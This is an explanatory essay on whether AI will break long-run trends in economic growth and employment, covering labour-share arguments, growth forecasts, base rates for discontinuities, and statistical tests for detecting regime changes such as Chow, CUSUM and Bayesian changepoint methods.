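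The history of the tractor does not fit this account well. Early tractors were much more useful for grain than for row crops, and farmers kept using horses only while that gap lasted. In the invented example, too, the tractor's advantage is twice as large in one job as in the other, and the horse still becomes unprofitable. Tabarrok concedes that producing more doesn't guarantee higher wages, since the price of what people make may fall faster than their output rises.

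His argument about tools is stronger. Farmers still earn a living, even though food has become so cheap, because they can drive tractors and horses cannot. New inventions and more equipment have raised human wages even as the number of competing workers grew. But farmers benefited from the tractor because it needed a driver. If AI can also operate the new tools, and more cheaply, better tools will not necessarily raise the value of a human operator.

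People can also own AI systems and spend the income, whereas horses could not own tractors. This is a good reason to expect that people as a group would not starve, but a weaker reason to expect jobs to last, because an owner can live well without working, while someone without savings may have only their work to sell. If the owners want things that people make, though, their spending will support wages. Tabarrok thinks much of that spending will go to whatever is hardest to automate, just as money saved through free internet searches now goes to restaurants and health care.

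Tabarrok says the worst case, which would prove him wrong, is robots with roughly human intelligence that are cheap enough to replace many workers but not clever enough to speed up invention or make everyone much richer. He would also be wrong if people spent most of their money on a new product that only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world.

### Where the saved money goes

In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings elsewhere. Demand for human labour disappears completely only if none of that money pays for human work at any stage of production, including delivering the goods and cleaning the building where they are made.

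Albrecht gives a lower bound on labour's share of spending. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, and labour accounts for at least 30 percent of the cost of everything else, such as care for the elderly, live performances and skilled trades. Labour would then still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending.

Workers now receive about two-thirds of GDP. If their share fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to be nearly 15 times as large for them to earn the same total. That would take about 136 years at 2 percent growth and about 28 years at 10 percent. Albrecht is right that workers can be better off with a falling share of a growing total, but if the share fell that far within a generation, growth would have to be very fast.

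Zero is also a very demanding definition of becoming like horses. American farms still had more than 3 million horses and mules in 1958, so even horses did not meet it then. A threshold effect in employment could be enormous and still leave millions of people in work.

Albrecht has better evidence that money has moved towards human work so far. Services now account for about two-thirds of American consumer spending, up from less than half in 1929, and they pay a larger share of their income to workers than factories and farms do. Industries that buy a lot of software pay 67 percent of their income to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy little. In one set of experiments, people would pay 44 percent more for an artwork that nobody else could have if a person had made it, but only 21 percent more if AI had.

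He takes seriously a counterargument by the economist Philip Trammell, who compares human services to the original Coca-Cola. Coke once had half of the American soda market, but its share fell below 20 percent as Diet Coke, energy drinks and sparkling water appeared, although many customers still liked it. If AI keeps inventing new things to buy, human services could lose their share of spending in the same way.

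The essay also describes how jobs in an industry can grow for decades and then shrink. When power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, the price fell, and people bought so much more that textile employment rose. Eventually people had enough cloth, and employment fell. Suppose a machine doubles output per worker. If sales triple, the industry needs 50 percent more workers, but if sales rise by only a fifth, it needs 40 percent fewer. Employment figures from the years of rapidly growing sales would not help predict the later decline, but figures on how much customers buy when prices fall might.

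### Whether AI counts as capital

Economic models usually divide inputs into labour (people) and capital (things such as buildings and machines). Some critics of mainstream economics think that calling AI capital, which seems natural because it runs on machines, can determine a model's conclusions in advance. Economists are used to capital that makes workers more productive, because someone has to operate it. An AGI could learn a new job, run a company or direct other machines, and in those respects it would be more like a worker.

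AGI could combine a property of human labour with a property of manufactured goods. When a population grows, the newcomers find new work to do, and when factories make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. Additional AGI systems could find new uses for themselves while the cost of making them kept falling, and each fall in cost would make more uses worthwhile. Shortages of chips or energy might slow this process, but a model that treats AI as simply better equipment leaves it out.

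*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models a third input, artificial labour, which does the work of people but which investors can own and pay to expand. The model's threshold depends on savings, not on a particular level of technology. At first, workers' savings from wages finance part of each new round of automation. "Breakaway" happens when savings from the income of machines and artificial labour can finance all of each new round.

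Suppose output is 100 and continued automation requires an investment of 25 a year. Owners of machines and AI save half of their income, and workers save a tenth. If owners receive 40 and workers 60, they save 20 and 6, so automation still depends on workers' savings. Once owners receive 50, they save 25 and can finance automation alone. If wages fall too quickly before that point, savings can fall short and automation can slow down. After that point, falling wages no longer slow automation.

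The average pay of people with jobs might not show such a transition. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs need a person, while average income in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

### Why growth forecasts range from 0.1 to 30 percent

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent, of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, near the bottom of that range, expects AI to raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia reach growth of 18 percent a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, but that figure compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The ratio between the annual rates is around 250.

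Many forecasts lie between these extremes. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 extra percentage points a year and one of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Korinek has published both this fairly moderate forecast and one of the most dramatic scenarios.

Much of the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumes that for the next decade AI will mainly help with tasks that have a clear measure of success, and that these make up about 5 percent of output. Korinek places tasks on a continuous scale of difficulty and assumes AI will keep moving up it. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly organisations will adopt AI and whether it can automate research. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel, using Acemoglu's method, questioned some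 of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey meant to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists and AI experts expected major progress in AI but no dramatic break in economic trends, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If AI advanced extremely rapidly by 2030, the experts expected GDP growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. They also expected only 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in that case, which would mean about 10 million fewer jobs.

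*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Better forecasts of AI ability would therefore narrow the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek but leave most of the disagreement among the surveyed experts in place.

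Past data can't easily resolve that disagreement, because AI may change the relationships that economists have measured. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes this criticism of the Jones and Tonetti model. AI could help scientists combine earlier discoveries, and companies have strong reasons to aim new inventions at whichever tasks are holding them back. In the model, however, new ideas improve machines across all tasks, with no special effort on the weak links. The essay suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, but acknowledges that such changes are much easier to propose than to model.

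A small change in one of these relationships can greatly affect growth. In the version of the Jones and Tonetti model where tasks done by humans dwindle but never disappear, one number measures how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas through better machines and higher output. Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if this number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at 0.95 for private business and about 2 for the computer industry.

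The estimate of 0.95 depends on how much harder each discovery makes the next one to find. Jones and Tonetti set this parameter at −2, based on studies of past research. At −1.8, with everything else the same, the estimate would be 1.02. Evidence from human research can hardly establish the parameter that precisely for research done by AI. Because growth changes very slowly when the number is close to 1, an economy just above 1 would have growth figures much like those of an economy just below 1 for decades.

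## How often long trends have broken

When forecasters can't tell from growth figures which of two models is right, they have to rely more on a prior, the probability they assign to a break before looking at the disputed evidence. One way to set this prior is to count how often similar trends have broken, but people can reasonably disagree about which trends are similar.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple formula for such cases in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial as

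(s + 1) / (n + 2)

American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If each year is a trial and none brought a lasting break, the chance of one next year is 1 in 152, or 0.7 percent, by Laplace's rule of succession. If each major technology is a trial instead, and five of them, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, left long-run growth unchanged, the same rule gives a 1 in 7, or 14 percent, chance that the next one will change it.

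These figures are closer than they look, because a technology takes much longer than a year to spread. After n trials without a break, the rule gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m trials will bring one. Five technologies in 150 years is one every 30 years, and the chance of a break in the next 30 years is 30 in 181, or 17 percent, compared with 14 percent from counting technologies. The gap is wider if AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. If it has its full effect within ten years, counting technologies still gives 14 percent, but counting years gives 6 percent.

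### What Laplace's rule assumes

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of a break and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from zero to 100 percent was equally likely. Those values average 50 percent, so someone who applied the rule in 1870 would have put the chance of a lasting break in the first year at 50 percent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends a lower starting probability based on similar cases or common sense.

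If the starting probability is 1 in k, a standard generalisation of the rule gives 1 / (k + n) after n trials without a break. Lowering the starting probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20 barely changes the estimate based on 150 years (1 in 152 becomes 1 in 170). The estimate based on five technologies drops from 1 in 7 to 1 in 25, because with so few trials the result depends mostly on the starting guess.

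*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), treats Laplace's rule as one of a family of rules. A forecaster has to choose the starting probability, how much weight to give it relative to the historical record, when that record begins and what counts as a trial.

These choices require judgment. Counting years treats 1885 and 2026 as equally good tests of whether machines can change the growth rate, although no machine in 1885 could do research. Counting technologies assumes AI is comparable to earlier ones such as electricity, which critics of the flat-trend argument dispute. The starting date matters too. A record that starts in 1870 leaves out the Industrial Revolution, when growth did change, so it will show a break only if another has happened since.

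Laplace used his rule of succession to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident.

### Large jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for breaks in the history of technology. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from questions on Facebook and Quora, people seeking a bounty, and image searches for steep graphs. They found usable data on 38 trends, including the longest bridge span and the power of explosives. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for it to stand out.

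Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had a robust jump of a hundred years or more, and ten events, including the development of nuclear weapons, accounted for all of these. Before then, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

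In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, but that such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. For a technology that may soon make a lot of progress in a short time, the 14 percent figure is more useful than the yearly chance, which makes jumps look negligible.

AI Impacts' researchers went looking for jumps, so they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 had made a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust one. That is 8 percent of the technologies, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends. Sempere's sample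 is less biased, but Sempere relied mainly on Wikipedia articles rather than measurements, which makes the judgements rougher.

### From better machines to social effects

The kind of trend makes a large difference even within AI Impacts' study.

| What the trend measures | Number of trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
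| A technical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else, including effects on whole industries and society | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Employment, economic growth and accident rates belong in the last row. The only trend in that row that jumped appears to be the number of books produced in Western Europe, for which the data points are 50 or 100 years apart. Grace is not surprised that such sparse data sometimes run a century ahead of the trend. Eight trends are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that jumps are much rarer in social statistics than in trends for machines.

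A machine can improve enormously without changing much else. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of progress at the previous rate. It never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Important inventions may also cause no measurable jump. AI Impacts found no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, partly because deaths were already falling quickly.

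Smooth progress can also have a sudden effect. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But early aircraft could not cross the Atlantic, so they did not affect the record for crossing it. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks that steady improvements in speed and range explain the jump. Anyone who tracked the range of aircraft could have foreseen this threshold effect.

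A commenter on Sempere's post objected to calling a technology's progress continuous just because someone later finds a smooth curve, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. This is a fair criticism of using such studies to forecast social effects, since even the collapse in American horse numbers was not a discontinuity.

For growth or employment, a lasting change in the rate may matter more than a jump. In a quick look, Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace cautions that the result needs checking, but it suggests that counting only jumps would miss few sharp changes in technological progress.

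### Growth over thousands of years

The record of economic growth looks much less stable when it starts before 1870. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides the last two million years into periods of roughly steady growth, which he calls modes. These are the figures from a May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
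|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output doubles more than a hundred times faster in each growth mode than in the one before. If another mode arrives and the pattern holds, output would double every one to two weeks. In Hanson's model, industrial growth reaches a doubling time of 6.3 years only after a long transition. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years.

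The model has a mixed record as a forecast. When Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but the actual increase was 37-fold. A version that added four modes together predicted 35-fold. Growth has not moved towards the faster rate since 2000, with world output taking about 19 years to double.

David Roodman treated the same history as one continuous acceleration in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy. Without its random shocks, the model is roughly

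growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

Roodman explains the acceleration using a hypothetical economy that starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because more output pays for more technology, which everyone can use at once.

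Taken literally, the model predicts infinite output, most likely around 2047. Roodman does not believe this and sees it as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources or the time it takes people to adopt inventions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used a similar model to project, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at its highest rate in 1968, and the rate had fallen by half by the time of Roodman's study.

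Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than predicted, even after Roodman added the intervening data. The model describes 12,000 years of growth well overall, but it underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution, the largest known break, and overestimates growth since 1990.

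### How good are the ancient figures?

Both models depend on estimates of population thousands of years ago, when most people lived close to subsistence and output therefore followed population. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces one widely used set of figures, covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15 percent.

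Garfinkel ran a similar regression on population estimates up to 1700 and found plausible values of B from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so these data cannot establish that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate could just as well have changed only once, as societies moved from farming to industry.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in the comments that much of the ancient data was unreliable. But he argued that removing it should make people less certain about the past, not convince them that growth changed only once. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and he thought a gradual acceleration with random variation was a simpler explanation than a few separate jumps. Roodman accepted that growth may have changed in bursts but pointed out that Hanson's model, which assumes this, also ends in runaway growth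 if one follows its logic through.

Garfinkel's criticism greatly weakens any forecast that depends on the exact shape of ancient growth, including the forecast of 2047. It weakens the claim that growth has sped up before much less. Garfinkel also wrote that if the growth rate has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 percent. Laplace's rule gives 75 percent if each completed growth mode counts as a trial and both gave way to a faster one. But that estimate is based on only two cases and doesn't include a date for the next jump.

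A forecast of when growth will next accelerate depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Christiano thinks it is more natural to expect an acceleration after a certain number of doublings than after a certain number of years. In Hanson's model, a farming economy completed about a sixth of a doubling in 150 years, whereas American income per person has doubled more than four times since 1870. Measured in doublings, the steady growth since then is a substantial part of history, which makes it stronger evidence that growth has settled down.

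### Clancy and Besiroglu on another acceleration

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who was then at the research group Epoch AI, debated what these past accelerations imply for AI. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. A decade at that rate would equal about 90 years of ordinary growth. Assuming AI could do most or all human work, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

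Besiroglu argued that accelerations of this size have happened before, with the rise of farming and of industry. Several East Asian economies had also grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries. Besiroglu concluded from this history that the prior probability of another acceleration should not be very low. Clancy accepted that the history showed another acceleration was possible, but replied that a sudden supply of intelligence had not caused any of the earlier ones.

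Catch-up growth shows that when people can copy existing technology, they can build factories, train workers and change institutions quickly enough for double-digit growth. It does not show that anyone can invent new technology that quickly.

Clancy's best argument was that automation has a long history. Suppose inventing new technology requires many tasks, and machines take over 1 percent of them each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which gives each about 1 percent more workers. But if new ideas are getting harder to find, each task may need 1 percent more hours every year. The two effects then cancel out, and growth stays steady. Growth would explode only if automation became much faster or machines took over every task.

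Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth probably required faster or complete automation, and expected AI to provide it. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to design them and reorganise factories around them. One AI system might automate many kinds of work at once, and companies could run more copies by buying more chips. Even if AI could only ever do three quarters of tasks, Besiroglu thought it could raise output at least tenfold. If that happened over a few decades rather than a century, growth would still be explosive for a while.

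Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Crops take time to grow, new drugs need clinical trials, many professions require a licence and audiences like to see human performers. No single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but together they might be. Besiroglu replied that AI could get around some of them, for example by testing many rocket designs at once instead of one after another. Clancy found many of these replies speculative and did not trust precise forecasts from economic models so far outside past experience.

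Clancy's history of automation explains why growth could stay at 2 percent for a century, which makes it better evidence than the flat record alone. But it supports a low probability only if AI automates work at about the old pace, an assumption Besiroglu rejects. Besiroglu ended up considering anything from 25 to 75 percent a balanced estimate, a range that still excludes Clancy's estimate.

### How far apart the estimates remain

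| Basis for the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average yearly rate | A robust jump of 100 years or more in one technological trend within 20 years | 2% |
| 150 years without a break, using Laplace's rule | A lasting break in growth within 20 years | 12% |
| Five technologies without a break, using Laplace's rule | The next technology breaks the growth trend | 14% |
| Two earlier growth modes that gave way, using Laplace's rule | A faster growth mode at some point | 75% |
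| Clancy's judgement | Explosive growth, given AI that can do most or all human work | 10–20% |
| Besiroglu's judgement | The same | 65% |

These probabilities are for different events, so averaging them would make no sense. Some of the disagreement comes from that difference. Clancy's figure is low partly because explosive growth is a demanding standard. Growth of 4 percent a year would double the American rate but still be far from explosive, and Clancy thinks advanced AI will very likely speed growth up to some extent.

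Counting the last 150 years by year or by technology makes little difference to the estimated chance of a break in growth over a generation. Starting the record before the Industrial Revolution matters much more, because the record then includes at least one break. The choice of precedent also matters much more. A prior of 5 to 15 percent for a lasting break in growth over the next few decades is reasonable if AI is like electricity. A prior above 50 percent is also defensible if AI is more like a rapid increase in the number of workers and researchers, which Besiroglu thinks drove earlier accelerations.

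Whichever prior people choose, they should not count the same evidence twice. The 1 in 152 figure from Laplace's rule already reflects the 150 steady years, so anyone who starts from it cannot use those years to lower it again.

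## Statistical tests for a change of regime and how late they are

Forecasters have to update whatever prior they start with as new figures arrive, and those figures are noisy. Three years of fast growth could be the start of a new regime or good luck. Economists use tests for structural breaks to tell the two apart.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. The analyst picks a date for some reason other than the data, such as the start of a war, and checks whether two averages, one for each side of the date, fit the figures much better than a single average. Two averages nearly always fit a little better, so the improvement has to be large compared with the remaining noise:

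F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − 2k)]

Here S₀ is the sum of squared errors around a single average, S₁ is the same sum around two averages, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients that may change (1 for an average, more for a regression).

Suppose growth over eight years is 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 percent, and a new technology arrived at the end of year 4. The overall average is 3, and the squared errors around it add up to 12. The averages before and after are 2 and 4, and the squared errors around them add up to 4. Using two averages reduces the total by 8, so F is 8 / (4/6), or 12. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 6 only about 5 percent of the time, so the test finds a break.

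### Searching every date

Usually nobody knows the date of the change. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest value. In the eight-year example, splits after years 2 to 6 give F values of 6.0, 4.0, 12.0, 4.0 and 0.4, so year 4 is still the best candidate.

The largest of many values is more likely to be high by luck, so it has to pass a higher cutoff. Donald Andrews worked out that cutoff in 1993. For a change in one coefficient and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, Hansen gives a cutoff of 12.16, compared with 6.63 when the analyst fixes the date in advance. Anyone who searched all the dates but used the lower cutoff would find a break in more than one in ten stable series. People make this mistake without noticing when they see a bend in a chart at 2023 and then test for a break in that year.

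Even the higher critical value can be too low in practice. Hansen applied the test to a model of American GDP growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a value of 27, just significant at the 1 percent level. He then simulated data of the same length with no break, and values that large turned up 10.6 percent of the time. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that false alarms are also more common when good and bad years cluster.

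The date of a break may be uncertain. Hansen's best estimate in that model was late 1980. One standard method gave a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011.

### Why recent breaks are the hardest to find

A test needs enough observations on both sides of a break to estimate an average for each. With only three years of data after the break, the estimate of the new average is very imprecise. Analysts therefore don't test for breaks near either end of the series, which they call trimming. For a series of T observations, *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) states the rule as a minimum distance of εT from each end and between breaks, where the user chooses ε. Hansen recommends 15 percent.

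For yearly growth from 1870 to 2025, that rule ends the search for a break at about 2002. A standard test on the series that defenders of the 2 percent trend cite would therefore exclude the years in which modern AI could have caused a break.

In 2003, Andrews published a test for a break at the end of a series. It compares a model's recent errors with its errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. Hansen applied it to the last three years of the GDP data, using eight forecasting horizons and two ways of weighting the errors. One of the sixteen p-values fell below 5 percent, about what chance alone would produce, and he saw no sign of a break.

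### Several breaks

A series may break more than once. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes the most widely used approach, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998. The analyst first tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of at least one. If the analyst rejects the first hypothesis, the next test compares one break with two, and so on until adding another break no longer improves the fit significantly.

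There are about 350,000 ways to place three breaks in 130 months of data. Bai and Perron's method finds the best dates without trying them all. It calculates the error for each of the 8,515 possible stretches of consecutive months, then builds the best combination from those.

### Monitoring a series as it grows

These tests look back over a finished series. Someone who repeats a 5 percent test every year will sooner or later get a false alarm, so live monitoring needs a different rule. The British statistician E. S. Page published one for factory quality control in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. To watch for a rise, the analyst updates a running sum each period:

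Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

Here xₜ is the new observation, μ is the old average, and K is an allowance, usually half the rise that the analyst wants to detect. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a chosen limit, h. Under ordinary noise the sum keeps returning to zero, but it climbs after a lasting rise.

Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent, and the analyst wants to catch a rise of one point, so K is 0.5. The limit is 6. If growth over the next seven years is 3, 1, 4.5, 3.5, 2, 4 and 5 percent, the sum is 0.5, 0, 2, 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5, and the alarm goes off in the seventh year.

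A lower limit detects a change sooner but gives more false alarms. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a limit of 6 gives a false alarm about once every 120 years and takes about 11 years on average to detect a one-point rise. Lowering the limit to 4 cuts the delay to about 7 years but gives a false alarm about every 42 years.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability instead of raising an alarm. Their method keeps track of the "run length", the time since the last break, and assigns a probability to every possible value of it. When a new figure arrives, the method:

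1. calculates how probable that figure was under each run length, using only the data since that run began;
2. multiplies the result by the probability that the run length already had;
3. gives a share H of each product to the possibility that a new run starts now, and the rest to the possibility that the old run continues;
4. rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The hazard, H, is the chance of a break in any one period. If breaks come every 50 years on average, H is 2 percent a year. Suppose growth in the old regime is 2 percent, give or take 1.5 points, and average growth in a new regime could easily be 4 points higher or lower. One year of 5 percent growth then raises the probability that a new regime has just begun from 2 percent to only 4 percent, while one year of 10 percent growth raises it above 99.9 percent.

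### How long detection takes

The delay depends on the size of the change relative to the noise. In the simplest case, the analyst knows the old average and the date of the possible break, and the years vary independently. The number of years needed is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth and δ is the rise in its average. The figure 1.645 comes from a one-sided test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and 0.842 from asking for 80 percent power, which means detecting a real rise four times out of five. With σ at 1.5 points and a rise of one point, n is 13.9, or about 14 years.

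| Rise in average growth | Years needed for 80 percent power | Chance of detection after 1 year | Chance of detection after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56 | 9% | 18% |
| 1 point | 14 | 16% | 44% |
| 2 points | 4 | 38% | 91% |
| 4 points | 1 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 8 points | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Detection takes longer in real conditions. If the analyst has to estimate the old average from only 30 earlier years, a one-point rise takes 26 years to detect instead of 14. If 30 percent of each year's deviation carries over into the next, detection takes about 25 years even when the old average is known. Having to search for the date of the change adds further delay.

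The table also shows how strong the evidence from a negative result is. Suppose that five years after AI came into wide use, a test finds no significant change in growth. That result has a probability of 95 percent if nothing changed and 56 percent if growth rose by one percentage point. The likelihood ratio is only 1.7, so the result is weak evidence against a one-point rise. It would be overwhelming evidence against an eight-point rise. If growth stays at 2 percent, people who expect AI to bring explosive growth therefore can't argue that the tests are too slow to detect it, although they can still argue that it will come later.

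### The productivity revival of the 1990s

American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, and economists took roughly five years to agree that it had. van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, collects what they wrote at the time. According to Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen, the improvement still looked cyclical in normal statistical tests as late as 1998. An analyst with data up to the third quarter of that year thought it was too early to tell. Professional forecasts of long-run productivity growth hardly moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000.

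Robert Gordon, a sceptic about computers, wrote in 1998 that productivity had not accelerated much. In 2000 he accepted that it had accelerated, but thought the gains were mostly in computer manufacturing and partly cyclical. By 2003 he had dropped that position, though he said it had been defensible on the data available earlier. Rapid growth in 2002 and 2003 had changed his estimate of the trend in the late 1990s.

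Some of the delay arose because statistical agencies revise productivity figures for years as they receive better information. Revisions in 1998 and late 1999 helped change economists' estimates. When van Norden tested Canadian productivity using the figures available at each date, the evidence for a slowdown since 1990 appeared and disappeared from year to year.

A model by James Kahn and Robert Rich does better by using several economic series at once. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that it detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. But its estimates for a given quarter can also change greatly later. According to van Norden, in September 2006 the model put the probability that the economy had been in a low-growth regime at the start of that year at well under 10 percent. By December 2008 the estimate for the same quarter was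 over 95 percent, and 15 months later it was under 60 percent.

The model's speed depends on a strong assumption, that any change must be a return to the growth patterns of the 1960s. Its two regimes, one fast and one slow, both describe past growth. If AI brought growth unlike anything in the past, the model would probably detect the change but have no regime that described it. In 2025, the model's estimated probability of a high-growth regime was 41 percent. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found no strong evidence of a shift yet, but thought that the mixed signals resembled those at the start of the 1990s revival.

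### Why none of these methods forecasts a break

All these methods compare later data with earlier data, so they can find a break only after it has happened. In the insurance office with 100 clerks, no test could have found a break in the staff numbers before year 10, when half the clerks left and the change was obvious without a test.

Adams and MacKay's method does give a probability that a break will come next year, but that probability is H, the hazard rate the analyst chose. If H is a constant 2 percent, it is still 2 percent after 150 flat years. Someone who expects AI to cross a threshold would choose a hazard rate that rises with machine ability, and data from before the threshold provide little evidence about which choice is right.

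A long delay is mainly a problem when detecting modest changes. A sudden collapse in employment would show up within months, but by then the people affected would already have lost their jobs.

### Slowing recovery as an early warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that come before a break. The best known is "critical slowing down": some systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. A simple model shows what to look for. Let x be a system's distance from its normal level, and let a be the fraction of that distance left after one period:

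next x = a × x + new shock

Half of a shock is gone after one period if a is 0.5, but only after between six and seven periods if a is 0.9. As a rises, shocks accumulate, so x resembles its previous value more closely and varies more widely. The first change shows up as a rise in the autocorrelation of x, which equals a. The variance of x is s² / (1 − a²), where s² is the variance of the shocks, so it almost quadruples as a goes from 0.5 to 0.9. An observer could see both changes while the average level of x stayed flat.

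Early warning signs would address the problem of flat data, but they work only under certain conditions. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) explains that theory predicts the signs only when a system drifts slowly towards particular kinds of tipping point and the shocks are mild. A sudden shock or a rapid change in conditions may tip the system without warning. The observer also needs frequent and precise measurements of the right variable.

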